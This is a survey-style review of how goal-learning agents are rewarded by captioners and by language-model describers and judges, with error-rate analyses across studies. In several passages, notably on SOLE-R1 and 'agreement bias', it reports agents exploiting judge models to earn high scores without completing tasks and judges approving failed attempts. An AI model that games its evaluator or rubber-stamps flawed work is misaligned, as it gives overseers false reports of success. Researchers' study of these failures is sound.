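Ensembles can help when their members differ enough. Tan and colleagues trained several copies of a language model on different questions and pooled their answers to decide the rewards, giving less weight to answers on which the copies disagreed. This did 6.2% better than the best method in which a single model rewarded itself, and came within 3.6% of training with correct answers. The method was meant to stop a model from repeatedly rewarding its own confident mistakes, which other copies may not share. A misunderstanding of "grow" that comes from the partner's descriptions would be harder for an ensemble to remove.

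Another option is to reduce the reward for goals that the agent seems to achieve too easily. Huang and colleagues give a reward only when the model's score passes a high threshold, and then subtract the share of recent time steps in which the model had classified the same instruction as fulfilled. If IMAGINE's reward function accepted "go left right" 90% of the time, the reward would shrink from 1 to 0.1. The method raised one agent's score in the game *Minigrid* from 12.4 to 37.5, but lowered the two agents' scores in *Crafter* by 15% and 12%. Its drawback for an autotelic agent is that it would also reduce the reward for goals the agent had really mastered.

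In MAGELLAN, by Gaven and colleagues, the agent instead chooses goals by learning progress. It estimates its chance of success at each goal now and at an earlier point in training, and favours goals where the two estimates differ most. The difference stays at zero for an impossible goal, so the agent seldom picks one except when choosing at random, which it still does 20% of the time late in training. The agent mastered all the achievable goals in Little-Zoo, where most goals are impossible.

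But MAGELLAN received its measure of success from the simulator. With a learned reward function, an agent that got better at triggering a false positive for a goal would appear to be making progress on it and would choose it more often. This preference would fade only once the agent could trigger the error every time.

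## Experiments with learned captioners in place of the scripted partner

A captioner is a model trained to produce descriptions from states, images or trajectories. It learns from examples which words fit which outcomes, so it can replace the scripted partner without anyone writing a test for each sentence. A captioner that works from camera images also doesn't need access to the simulator's state. But captioners need training examples, and their descriptions are sometimes wrong. Three systems published between 2019 and 2023 each used a different source of examples: the agent's own successes, a mixture of human and synthetic captions, and crowd workers.

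### Naming goals from the agent's own successes

In *HIGhER*, Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to follow instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball" in a ten-by-ten grid containing ten objects. Each object has a size, shade, colour and type. The agent receives a reward if it picks up a matching object within 40 steps, and the episode ends if it picks up the wrong one. When the agent fails, it receives no description of what it did.

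When the agent follows an instruction correctly, the instruction also describes the final state, so HIGhER stores the two as a training pair. The captioner, a neural network, learns from these pairs to generate an instruction for a given state. If the agent later picks up a large dark red key instead of the requested object, the captioner generates an instruction for that outcome. HIGhER then applies hindsight relabelling, adding the trajectory to the policy's memory a second time as a success at the new instruction.

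Cideron and colleagues switched the captioner on after 1,000 successes, when about 18% of its instructions were correct. Switching it on at the start or after 2,000 successes made no difference to the agent's final success rate. After five million steps, the captioner's accuracy had reached 78%, and the agent did nearly as well as one with a program that relabelled its failures perfectly. An agent without relabelling still succeeded only about 10% of the time.

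That 10% is roughly the success rate of an agent that picks up one of the ten objects at random, which is how HIGHgER gets started. At that rate, 1,000 successes take about 10,000 episodes. If random behaviour succeeded once in 10,000 episodes, 1,000 successes would take ten million. In *ETHER*, Denamganaï, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) call this dependence on early luck prohibitive. Their system first trains two networks on a guessing game in which one describes a scene in an invented language and the other picks out the scene. It then matches the invented words to the words of the instructions. The match was imperfect, but the agent still learned faster.

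Denamganaï and colleagues also explain why a system can't train its captioner and its test of success only to maximize reward. A captioner that always named the same goal, combined with a test that accepted everything, would earn the maximum reward. HIGhER avoids this because the environment has confirmed every example its captioner learns from. An autotelic agent would need a social partner to confirm its examples.

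A captioner with only 18% accuracy still helps the agent. Cideron and colleagues tested the effect of wrong captions by making the perfect relabelling program replace each of the four attributes with a wrong one at a fixed probability. When that probability was 50%, the whole instruction was correct only about 6% of the time, yet the agent did 80% as well as with perfect relabelling. Most of those instructions still contain some correct words, and on average 1.7 attributes are enough to identify an object.

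The swaps were also random. If an attribute has at least three values and the wrong ones are equally likely, the correct word is still the most common label. A captioner that called every purple object blue could do more harm, because purple objects would have no correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

### Rewarding captions that resemble the goal

Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used captions to calculate the reward itself. Their system, ELLM, explores Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. A language model reads a text description of the scene and suggests goals such as "chop tree". After each action, a captioner describes what happened, and a published text encoder, E, converts the caption and the goal into vectors. The reward is

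r = cos(E(caption), E(goal)) if this is above a threshold T, and 0 otherwise

The cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. If the language model suggests several goals, the agent receives the highest of their rewards.

In the main experiments, the captioner was a hand-written program that described the agent's action with a verb and a noun. With these true captions, ELLM unlocked about six of Crafter's achievements per episode. An agent rewarded by exact tests for sensible goals unlocked about nine, and methods that only sought novelty unlocked fewer than three. Du and colleagues then trained a captioner on 847 human labels and 900 synthetic ones. ELLM performed worse with this captioner, but they still consider it robust to the captioner's mistakes. The comparison rests on three training runs.

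The learned captioner wrote full sentences, such as "You built a sword out of wood", which rarely matched the wording of a goal. Du and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold to 0.5. The following example, with made-up similarities for the goal "chop tree", shows the effect of the threshold:

| Caption | Tree chopped? | Similarity | Reward if T = 0.5 | Reward if T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
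| You cut down a tree | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| You gathered some wood | Yes | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 (false negative) |
| You chopped the grass | No | 0.62 | 0.62 (false positive) | 0 |
| You stared at the sea | No | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold removes the false positive but creates a false negative. No threshold classifies all four correctly, because the caption about grass is closer to the goal than the one about wood.

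Du and colleagues measured both errors on recordings of a skilled agent. With the threshold at 0.5, the reward missed 11% of achievements on average. False positives were common, especially between achievements that shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". The worst case was "chop grass". People had described the result of chopping grass, a sapling, so the reward missed this achievement every time. But it usually rewarded "chop grass" when the agent chopped a tree, so an agent practising that goal would learn to chop trees.

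These errors had a limited effect on the results in Crafter because the researchers counted how many different achievements the agent unlocked, regardless of what it had been rewarded for. Chopping a tree counted even if the reward was for grass. The errors would matter more for an autotelic agent trying to master each goal separately.

ELLM's learned captioner still depended on the simulator. Its inputs included the agent's inventory and a list of visible objects, along with the images. Du and colleagues used it only on actions that had succeeded, so something other than the captioner had already ruled out the failures.

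An agent can also compare images with the goal without captioning them first. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, did this with CLIP, a model that converts images and text into comparable vectors. They tested it on 18 pairs of images in which a simulated robot made progress on a task. CLIP gave a positive reward for 13 pairs and the best captioning method did so for 12, a negligible difference. The captioning method had two sources of error. Some captions described progress that hadn't happened, such as a peg "partially inserted" when it was lying on the table. The text encoder also gave similar vectors to captions with different meanings.

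### Spreading a few thousand annotations over 80,000 demonstrations

*Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses a robot dataset with little variety in its language. People steered a robot through 80,000 demonstrations in an office kitchen, following 551 fixed commands such as "open the top drawer". For 2,800 demonstrations, crowd workers looked at the first and last images and wrote two descriptions of what the robot had done, in their own words.

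The method, DIAL, fine-tunes CLIP on these 5,600 descriptions. It then scores about 18,700 candidate sentences, roughly half from the crowd workers and half from the language model GPT-3, and attaches the best matches to each demonstration rather than composing new sentences. A policy learns by imitation to reproduce the robot's movements when given the new label, so DIAL relabels trajectories without calculating a reward.

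Xiao and colleagues varied how many sentences DIAL attached to each demonstration, either by fixing the number or by requiring a minimum probability. People rated a sample of the labels for accuracy. The researchers then tested each policy in 80 trials on instructions not used in its training.

| Sentences attached | Number of labels | Accurate labels | Success on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
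| None | 0 | – | 42.5% |
| Ten best | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Three best | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| Single best | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

Success rises with label accuracy until the last row, which has more accurate labels but fewer than half as many. Success in the last two rows differs by only three trials, so the best setting is uncertain. The ten-best set contains about 456,000 correct labels, 17 times as many as the set that worked best, but they didn't make up for its 344,000 wrong ones.

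Even the best policy learned from a dataset in which nearly a third of the labels were wrong. Imitation probably helps the policy tolerate these errors, because a mislabeled demonstration still shows a competent movement. The people steering the robot had already discarded failed demonstrations, so DIAL's captioner never had to describe them. An autotelic agent produces many failed attempts, especially early in training.

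### Outcomes that captioners can't name or don't mention

IMAGINE's reward function accepts any goal sentence as input, including one the agent has just composed. A captioner instead maps an outcome to a sentence, so it can only lead to rewards for outcomes it can describe. HIGhER's captioner can combine familiar words to describe a new object, but it can't produce "Do not pick the red ball" or "Pick the red ball or the blue key". DIAL can only choose from a list of candidate descriptions, and it used only 3,675 of them. It also uses only the first and last images, so it can't describe how the robot moved an object.

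ELLM's similarity measure loosens this limit because the agent can earn a reward even when the caption and the goal are worded differently, but this also causes its false positives.

A captioner also tends to produce only one of several true sentences. With closed-world labelling, each omission would create a wrong label, but HIGhER and DIAL use captions only as positive examples, so an omission only loses information. The omissions are unlikely to be random, because the captioner learns what to mention from its training examples. If those examples always mention the sapling and never "chop grass", the captioner will never mention "chop grass" either, and lowering the reward function's threshold can't recover a goal that has no positive labels.

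Accuracy also depends on the training data. DIAL's labels were far less accurate when Xiao and colleagues used CLIP without fine-tuning it on robot data, or trained the same kind of model on the robot data alone. HIGhER's captioner learns from what the agent can already achieve, so it gets the fewest examples of the goals the agent finds hardest.

### Video-language models that relabel trajectories

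Many systems since 2025 have used large vision-language models, whose general training gives them a much wider vocabulary than HIGhER's captioner. Their accuracy varies widely. *CAST* (2025) used one to label a mobile robot's past movements, and only about 60% of the labels were correct. The model was good at recognising landmarks but often misjudged how the robot moved relative to them, for example describing it as following a path when it had left the path. The labels still improved the policy, whereas DIAL's policy did worse than with no relabelling when 57% of its labels were accurate. The accuracy a captioner needs evidently depends on the task and on how the policy uses its labels.

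Videos of people may be easier to label. *Action Intent as a Bridge* (2026) found that 96.7% of sampled model-written instructions for such videos were accurate. Labels of movement were again less accurate (82.4%) than labels of grasping (96.4%).

Other projects try to get more detail from each trajectory. *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026) uses a vision-language model to split robot recordings by subgoal and label each part. *FineVLA* (2026) trains a captioner on human-verified descriptions of robot videos, then uses it to annotate more videos. This resembles DIAL's approach, but the captioner writes its own sentences and describes the whole action step by step.

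An agent can also give less weight to captions that look unreliable. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, trained an agent to follow directions through simulated buildings. When the agent strayed from the route, a vision-language model wrote new directions describing the path it had taken. They chose a general-purpose model because they expected a captioner trained on expert routes to struggle with detours, though they did not test this. Adding the new directions, each weighted by how well it matched the images, raised success in unfamiliar buildings from 57.2% to 62.6%. Success was only 58.6% when all the new directions had full weight.

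*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) showed that relabelling can work even when the agent has never succeeded at its task. The robot policy makes eight attempts at an instruction and learns from the differences in reward between them, so it learns nothing if all eight fail. A vision-language model watches one failed attempt, receives a list of the objects in the scene, and writes an instruction that matches what the robot did. The model then scores all eight attempts against the new instruction, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it is unsure.

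In simulation, the policy initially never closed the microwave, but some of its attempts could be relabelled as "Pull the microwave door open". With this extra practice, its success rate at closing the microwave eventually reached 94%. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions between groups of attempts, the success rate was 0%, so the benefit depended on matching each instruction to the right behaviour. On a physical robot arm, relabelling raised the success rate on a new task from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% without relabelling.

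The model could also answer "Nothing" if the robot hadn't touched anything. Removing this option, the "unsure" score or the list of objects made relabelling less effective. But an option to abstain can backfire with a weaker model. When Zhang and colleagues gave a much smaller model the option "No actions completed", it chose that answer for every image.

HIGhER's captioner started with no language and could learn it only from the agent's successes, whereas Xu and colleagues used a captioner that was already trained. Their policy had also learned to handle objects from demonstrations of other tasks. Their robot was not autotelic, since people chose the task and judged whether the robot succeeded. Relabelling also requires the robot to do something worth describing, and Xu and colleagues note that a policy that keeps repeating the same movement provides little of this.

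## Experiments with language models as describer and judge

A general-purpose language model can both describe what an agent did and judge whether it reached a goal, so it can replace the social partner and the learned reward function. Nobody has to write tests or collect labelled examples, because the model has already learned from ordinary text what "slice" and "potato" mean. Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) built an autotelic agent called LMA3 this way in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*.

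### A text kitchen and a memory of action sequences

LMA3 acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. An episode lasts 25 steps. At each step the agent picks one of 30 to 50 available actions, and the game prints the result, for example that the agent has fried a carrot on the stove.

After each episode, LMA3 sends the transcript to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in two separate calls. In the first, the model acts as the describer and lists up to ten goals the agent achieved, with the step at which it first achieved each one. In the second, the model acts as the judge. It receives the transcript again with a list of goals, and answers yes or no to whether the agent achieved each one. The list contains the goal the agent was pursuing, any subgoals, and all the goals from the describer. Colas and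 colleagues included the describer's goals because they expected some of them to be made up.

Both calls include worked examples. The judge's examples cover two kinds of goal that IMAGINE could not rule out. For "Cook an omelet", the answer is no because the game contains no omelets, and for "achieved goal: do xx", the answer is no because the goal makes no sense.

LMA3 stores one action sequence for each goal sentence and replays it whenever it pursues that goal, instead of training a policy. It fills the remaining steps with random actions, favouring those it has seldom tried. Replay works because the kitchen starts every episode in the same state and each action always has the same effect. Many of the stored sequences would fail if someone moved the knife to another drawer. Colas and colleagues chose this method to limit the number of language model calls they had to pay for, and they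 say they were not testing whether the skills generalize.

A memory like this is very sensitive to false positives. A policy trained on thousands of attempts can still learn when some rewards are wrong, but here a single false positive is enough to store a sequence that doesn't work. The agent also keeps only the shortest sequence for each goal, so a short sequence that the judge wrongly accepted would replace a longer one that worked.

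Errors in timing can do the same damage, because the agent ends the sequence at the step where the goal was supposedly achieved. One of the describer's worked examples puts "cut a yellow potato" at step 84, when the player picks the potato up, but the player slices it at step 85, so a sequence ending at step 84 would leave out the slicing.

### Goals that the describer leaves out

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions, including "cook two red ingredients", "refrigerate the yellow apple" and "waste food". This counts sentences, so "grab the knife" and "pick up the knife" would be two goals.

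To test whether the LMA3 agent had learned anything people would want from it, Colas and colleagues wrote 69 goals by hand, mostly about picking up, cutting, cooking and eating particular ingredients, and an exact test for each goal. They did not use these goals to train LMA3. Most versions of LMA3 could achieve a large fraction of the goals, but they did worse than an agent trained on the exact tests.

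The researchers then ran an exact relabeller, a program that detects any of the 69 goals whenever it occurs, over the action sequences already in LMA3's memory. With no further practice, success rose to 98%, compared with 100% for the agent trained on the exact tests. The agent had therefore already achieved nearly all of the goals, and most of the shortfall came from the descriptions.

Colas and colleagues explain that the describer sometimes mentioned other things instead of these achievements. This is likely, since its instructions call for the most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals, and opening the fridge doesn't fit that description. Differences in wording may also explain some of the gap. The memory is organised by sentence, so a sequence stored under "grab the cookbook" might not be found when the test uses "pick up the cookbook". One of the 69 goals is a four-sentence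 instruction to the player, beginning "You are hungry!", to follow the recipe in the cookbook. No describer would produce that text by itself, yet after the search, two of the five LMA3 runs could complete the recipe.

As with HIGhER and DIAL, these omissions only lose information, because LMA3 never counts an unmentioned goal as a failure.

A person can easily influence what the describer mentions by changing its worked examples. Colas and colleagues replaced the eleven simple goals in these examples, such as "roast a white onion", with more elaborate ones, such as "use the oven for the second time". The agent then collected a wider variety of goals for the rest of training, and more of them combined several actions. Success on the 69 goals after the search was no better, at 98% with the elaborate examples and 99% without, but those goals are simple, so the test could hardly have shown a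 benefit.

#### Whether models and people find the same things worth mentioning

Colas and colleagues offer the language model as a crude model of human interests. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related assumption in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. They compared five models with 175 people in a potion-brewing game. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions to attempt and then guessed its ingredients. Nobody was paid for learning any particular recipe, so players' choices reflected their own interests.

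People typically explored several potions and then practiced the recipes in rotation. Most of the models kept returning to a potion they had already solved, or did poorly throughout. Three of the five models chose easy potions more often than people did. Repeated runs of the same model were also much more alike than individual people were. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception: its preference for easy potions was similar to people's, but its choices varied less. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as a human participant would, made little difference.

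These results concern what models choose to attempt rather than what they mention, so they don't show that LMA3's describer is unusual in what it mentions, but they give a reason to check. If copies of a model share the same preferences, they may also leave out the same achievements, and running the agent again would not recover them. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same transcripts to models and people and comparing what they mention.

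#### The cost

The experiments took 550,000 calls to the model and cost about $4,400 at 2023 prices, or about $240 per full run. Colas and colleagues estimated that training a neural policy would take around a million episodes and cost $22,400 per run. They suggest using the language model's answers to train smaller describers and reward functions for a particular environment. An agent would then have a learned reward function, as in IMAGINE, with a language model supplying the labels.

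### What a yes from the judge is worth

Colas and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 100 trajectories, 56 successes and 44 failures. The judge rejected 9% of the successes and accepted 9% of the failures. It therefore accepted about 51 successes and 4 failures, which gives a precision of about 93%.

That figure depends on more than half of the attempts being successful. An agent working on a difficult goal might succeed in only 5% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 would then be successes, and the judge would accept about 45 of them. It would also accept 9% of the 950 failures, or about 86. Only 35% of its positive answers would be right. In general, if s is the share of attempts that succeed,

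precision = 0.91s ÷ (0.91s + 0.09(1 − s))

| Share of attempts that succeed | Precision |
|---|---|
| 56% | 93% |
| 20% | 72% |
| 5% | 35% |
| 1% | 9% |

The false-positive rate is uncertain because it is estimated from four mistakes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%, so at the 5% success rate, precision could be between roughly 19% and 54%.

A yes from the judge is probably more reliable when it checks a goal the describer listed than when it checks a new and difficult goal the agent is pursuing. The describer lists only what it believes the agent achieved, so most of those goals should be real successes. The agent can succeed much less often at a new and difficult goal, so a larger share of the judge's yeses would be wrong.

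LMA3's memory makes this worse. Suppose the agent fails at a goal in 20 different ways, and the judge's errors are independent. The chance that the judge accepts at least one of these failures is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. The agent would then store a failed sequence as its solution. With the same judge, a policy trained by averaging over many attempts would be safer. Rad and colleagues measure a judge by its recall minus its false-positive rate. This judge scores 0.82, well above the level at which random errors stop a policy from improving.

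Colas and colleagues also measured how well LMA3 had mastered the goals it discovered, but they used the same judge. The 69 hand-written goals are better evidence because they have exact tests.

### From text to images

The game's text already states the outcome of each action, so LMA3's describer mostly has to select and rephrase. A describer that works from camera images also has to work out what happened. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (Sumers, Marino and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this with Flamingo, a model that takes images and text as input and produces text.

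Their agent moved around a simulated 3D house and had to lift a named object. It already knew how to lift things but not the names of the ten objects in the test. The researchers let it lift whatever it picked in about 10,000 episodes, then showed Flamingo the last image of each episode and asked what the object was. They then trained the agent to imitate its own behaviour, with Flamingo's answers as the instructions.

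Only 54.7% of Flamingo's answers contained the right name, but training on them raised the agent's success rate from 7.1% to 64.4%. With perfect labels, the rate reached 97.9%. Giving Flamingo 32 example images with correct answers raised the share of right names to 77.2%, but the agent trained on these better labels succeeded only 52.9% of the time.

The difference came from the kind of mistake Flamingo made. Without examples, its wrong answers were mostly irrelevant, such as "a raycasting object". These labels did little harm because nobody would ask the agent to lift such an object. With examples, Flamingo learned which names were likely and guessed one of them when the answer was unclear, often naming something in the background. These mistakes did more harm because calling a car a plane, for instance, gives the agent a false example of "lift a plane".

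Flamingo's confidence helped separate correct labels from incorrect ones. When Sumers and colleagues discarded the least confident half of the labels, the agent trained with examples rose to 78.6%, while the one trained without them rose only to 66.1%. Across all the objects and sets of labels, the best predictor of success was how often labels that named one of the ten objects were correct. The overall share of correct labels was a much weaker predictor.

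Flamingo could also describe the same episode differently depending on the question. When it was asked for an object's colour instead of its name, its descriptions were used to train an agent to lift objects by colour with 80.6% success. It was less reliable at classifying objects as food or toys. The food in the house was obviously plastic, so Flamingo often called it a toy, which was reasonable but not the intended answer. Giving Flamingo three example images of each of four objects raised the agent's success from 60.8% to 82.8%.

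### General-purpose models that judge recorded attempts

Colas and colleagues noted in 2023 that even the best video models needed extra training before they could recognise success in a particular environment. By 2025, researchers were using general-purpose models to judge success without that training. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent from Google DeepMind that plays 3D video games from the screen image. Another model, Gemini, scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

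The team tested this in ASKA, a survival game the agent had not trained on. At first the agent succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average was higher than that of experienced human players.

Gemini also produced those scores, so they would have risen whether the agent was getting better at the tasks or just better at getting high scores from Gemini. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts. This agreement shows that the judge ranks attempts sensibly, but it doesn't establish the false-positive rate at a threshold of 50. The score also reflects how directly the agent went about the task, not only whether it achieved the goal.

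Some evidence doesn't depend on the judge. People gave instructions to an agent trained this way, with Gemini also choosing the practice tasks, and tried to advance through the game. Within an hour the trained agent built a shelter, getting much further than the original agent. The judge must therefore have been accurate enough to teach some real skills.

#### Error rates on computer tasks

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error for 14 model configurations. Working mainly from screenshots, the models judged about 1,300 attempts by agents to carry out tasks on websites and desktop computers. They showed a strong tendency to approve of whatever the agent did, which the researchers call agreement bias, and often wrote out reasons why a flawed attempt was acceptable.

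The table shows some of their results alongside those for LMA3's judge. The last column applies the same arithmetic as before.

| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 5% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo, in LMA3's text kitchen | 91% | 9% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 45% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-5, after first stating what success requires | 85% | 13% | 26% |

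Although GPT-5 is a much stronger model than gpt-3.5-turbo, it accepted failures as successes at more than twice the rate, at least partly because its tasks were harder to judge. It is harder to tell whether an agent has bought the cheapest suitable phone case than whether it has fried a carrot, especially when the game's text states that the carrot was fried. LMA3's error rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would do outside a text game.

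Recall above 90% also did not reliably indicate that a judge was useful. In one experiment, an agent retried web tasks after reading a judge's verdict and reflecting on what had gone wrong. Its success rate rose by up to 21 percentage points over three rounds when the verdicts were correct, but it soon stopped improving when an ordinary model was the judge, because the model had approved many of the failed attempts.

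The last row of the table shows Andrade and colleagues' remedy. The judge first sees only the task and the opening screen, and writes down what a good attempt would involve. It then uses what it wrote to judge the attempt. With this method, the agent that retried its tasks gained up to 10 points.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) goes further in the same direction. Its judge breaks the task into separate criteria before seeing the attempt, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. If the screenshots contradict the agent's own account, the judge goes by the screenshots. Its false-positive rate was between 1% and 8%, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges. Rosset and colleagues credit the design for this improvement, although the earlier judges also ran on older models. Even these low rates matter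 when success is rare. If 5% of attempts succeed and the judge detects all of them, 84% of the attempts it accepts are real successes at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 40% are at a rate of 8%.

Published error rates for judges can be ambiguous. *Fara-7B* (2025), which describes a model trained to operate a computer, reports that its judges agreed with people 83.3% of the time, with false positives at 16.7% and false negatives at 18.4%. Under the usual definitions, these figures are consistent only if nearly every attempt in the sample failed. The error rates may have been calculated differently, for example as the share of accepted attempts that were wrong.

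#### Robots

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found the same bias in models that watch robots. They tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous. The models were nearly perfect when an object visibly moved to where it should be, but close to guessing when success depended on contact between two parts. On assembly tasks of this kind, no model had a balanced accuracy above 0.60. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of successes and failures judged correctly, so guessing gives 0.50. LMA3's judge would score 0.91. Cropping the video to the relevant part of the scene improved the best judge by 2.4 percentage points.

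*RoboReward* shows what such errors cost a robot that learns from them. Its 22 models rated attempts from 1, no progress, to 5, complete success. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, by 0.91. The study's own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on rated robot videos, was off by 0.67. A real robot arm then practised two tasks with rewards from different sources:

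| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| *RoboReward*'s 8-billion-parameter model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so 80% and 90% differ by only two trials. The gap between the two models is much larger, although their average errors differ by only about a quarter of a point. An average error doesn't show whether a model rates attempts too high or too low, or whether the robot can exploit its mistakes.

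*SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains a video model to supply a robot's rewards, examined failed training runs to see how often robots exploited their judges. With general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini as judges, runs usually failed because the robot found behaviour that earned high scores without completing the task. Runs with *SOLE-R1*'s own model more often failed because the rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from. All the models sometimes gave partial credit because an object was close to its target or lined up with it.

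Partial credit can be useful. In simulation, *RoboReward* compared a model trained to answer yes or no with one trained to rate progress, and the robot learned considerably faster from the progress ratings. Andrade and colleagues found that agreement bias was worse when the judge had to choose between success and failure. LMA3's judge can only answer success or failure, so it must count a half-completed goal as one or the other.

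### When the describer and the judge make the same mistake

LMA3 relies on the judge to catch the describer's errors, but the two are the same model reading the same transcript. Suppose the describer produces 1,000 descriptions and 200 of them are false. The judge accepts 91% of the true ones, or 728. If its mistakes are independent of the describer's, it also accepts 9% of the false ones, or 18, and only 2.4% of the accepted descriptions are wrong. But whatever misled the describer may mislead the judge too. If the judge accepts half of the false descriptions, 12% of those that reach the agent's memory are wrong.

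The judge's measured false-positive rate doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because it is an average over 44 failures rather than the rate for descriptions that the same model had got wrong.

Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, review many systems in which language models criticise their own or each other's work. They report that correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of the model it criticises, and that debates between models with shared biases tend to end in redundant agreement.

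*RoboReward* shows how hard it can be to keep the describer and the judge separate. To create examples of failure, it kept videos of successful attempts but changed the instructions. For example, it paired a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot with an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf. GPT-5 mini described each video, planned the new instructions, and checked the finished examples, rejecting those that didn't match its own judgment. People then reviewed every example in the test set, but they could see GPT-5 mini's reasoning as they did.

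GPT-5 mini ranked second of the 22 models on the resulting test. On the portion where people themselves had rated the robots' attempts, it was slightly less accurate than an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that ranked seventh overall. The difference is small and could have other causes, but GPT-5 mini had an advantage on the test because it had already been used to remove answers that differed from its own.

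An obvious precaution is to use different models as describer and judge. *AgentHER* (2026), a system that relabels the failed attempts of language-model agents, uses an OpenAI model to write the new instruction and a Qwen model to check it. It instructs the Qwen model not to defer to the OpenAI model and to accept only claims that the record clearly supports.

Using different models as describer and judge should catch mistakes peculiar to one model, but not those that many models share. Andrade and colleagues found agreement bias even when the judge and the agent came from different model families. They studied judges of an agent's actions, not of another model's descriptions, but a describer and a judge from two companies could both lean towards yes. Taking the majority of several answers from the same judge did not solve the problem. On failed web tasks, a single answer was right only 48%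 of the time, so the majority was often wrong too.

It may help more to have the judge state a goal's requirements before it sees the transcript. LMA3's describer writes each goal after reading the transcript, so the wording already fits the model's interpretation of what happened. The judge could instead receive only the goal and list what the transcript would have to contain. For "find a knife and cut a potato with it", the list would include a line in which the agent picks up a knife and a later line in which it cuts a potato. The judge would then look for those lines in the transcript. If the model misinterprets a word in the goal, however, its requirements will be wrong.

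People could measure the shared errors by checking a sample of the descriptions that the judge accepted. With the invented figures above, 200 accepted descriptions would contain about 5 false ones if the describer's and judge's errors were independent, and about 24 if the judge accepted half of the describer's mistakes.

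## Studies in which people describe or judge what the agent did

In the founding experiments on autotelic agents, Lair and colleagues (LE2) and Colas and colleagues (IMAGINE) used scripted partners instead of people to describe what the agent had done, and LMA3 used a language model. The closest evidence about human partners comes from studies of robots and simulated characters that mostly pursue goals chosen by people. These studies can show whether ordinary people's comments are good enough to train a reward function, but not how people would cope with an agent that keeps inventing new goals.

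### Describing clips of a robot at play

In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) collected descriptions of what a simulated robot arm did at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons. People had steered the arm for about seven hours, doing whatever they liked with these objects. The recordings yielded about ten million overlapping clips of one to two seconds each, and untrained annotators described 10,000 of them.

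Lynch and Sermanet showed annotators each clip on a loop, with its first and last frames beside it, and had them type an answer to the question "How do I go from start to finish?" Answers such as "press the red button and then release it" look like instructions, but they serve as descriptions because the annotators wrote them afterwards. Lynch and Sermanet told annotators to mention only the main actions, such as "open the drawer" rather than a list of hand movements, because that is what someone would say to a household robot. They also tried asking for several sentences per clip, but people struggled to find different ways of describing a simple action, and the same budget covered fewer clips.

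The sentences trained a policy, not a reward function. The policy learned to imitate the recorded movements, usually with a clip's last frame as the goal and occasionally with a sentence. On 18 tasks, it succeeded 68.6% of the time with typed goals, while a policy given images as goals succeeded 66.4% of the time. Describing one clip in a thousand was therefore enough for sentences to replace images as goals. The test was fairly lenient, because about three quarters of its sentences also appeared in the training data. When people's instructions used synonyms the policy had never seen, success fell to 37.6%, or 60.2% for a version with a pre-trained language encoder.

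The annotators' job was also easy in one respect, because a person was steering the arm in every clip, usually with some purpose. An agent that is still learning does many things that are hard to describe.

### Descriptions that train a robot's reward function

In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) asked people to describe 3,000 recordings of a real robot arm. The recordings came from the memory of an agent that was learning to use drawers, markers and other objects on a desk, and some of its behaviour was close to random. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched each recording from three camera angles and summarised it in one sentence, phrased as a command. The researchers collected two sentences per recording, 6,000 in all.

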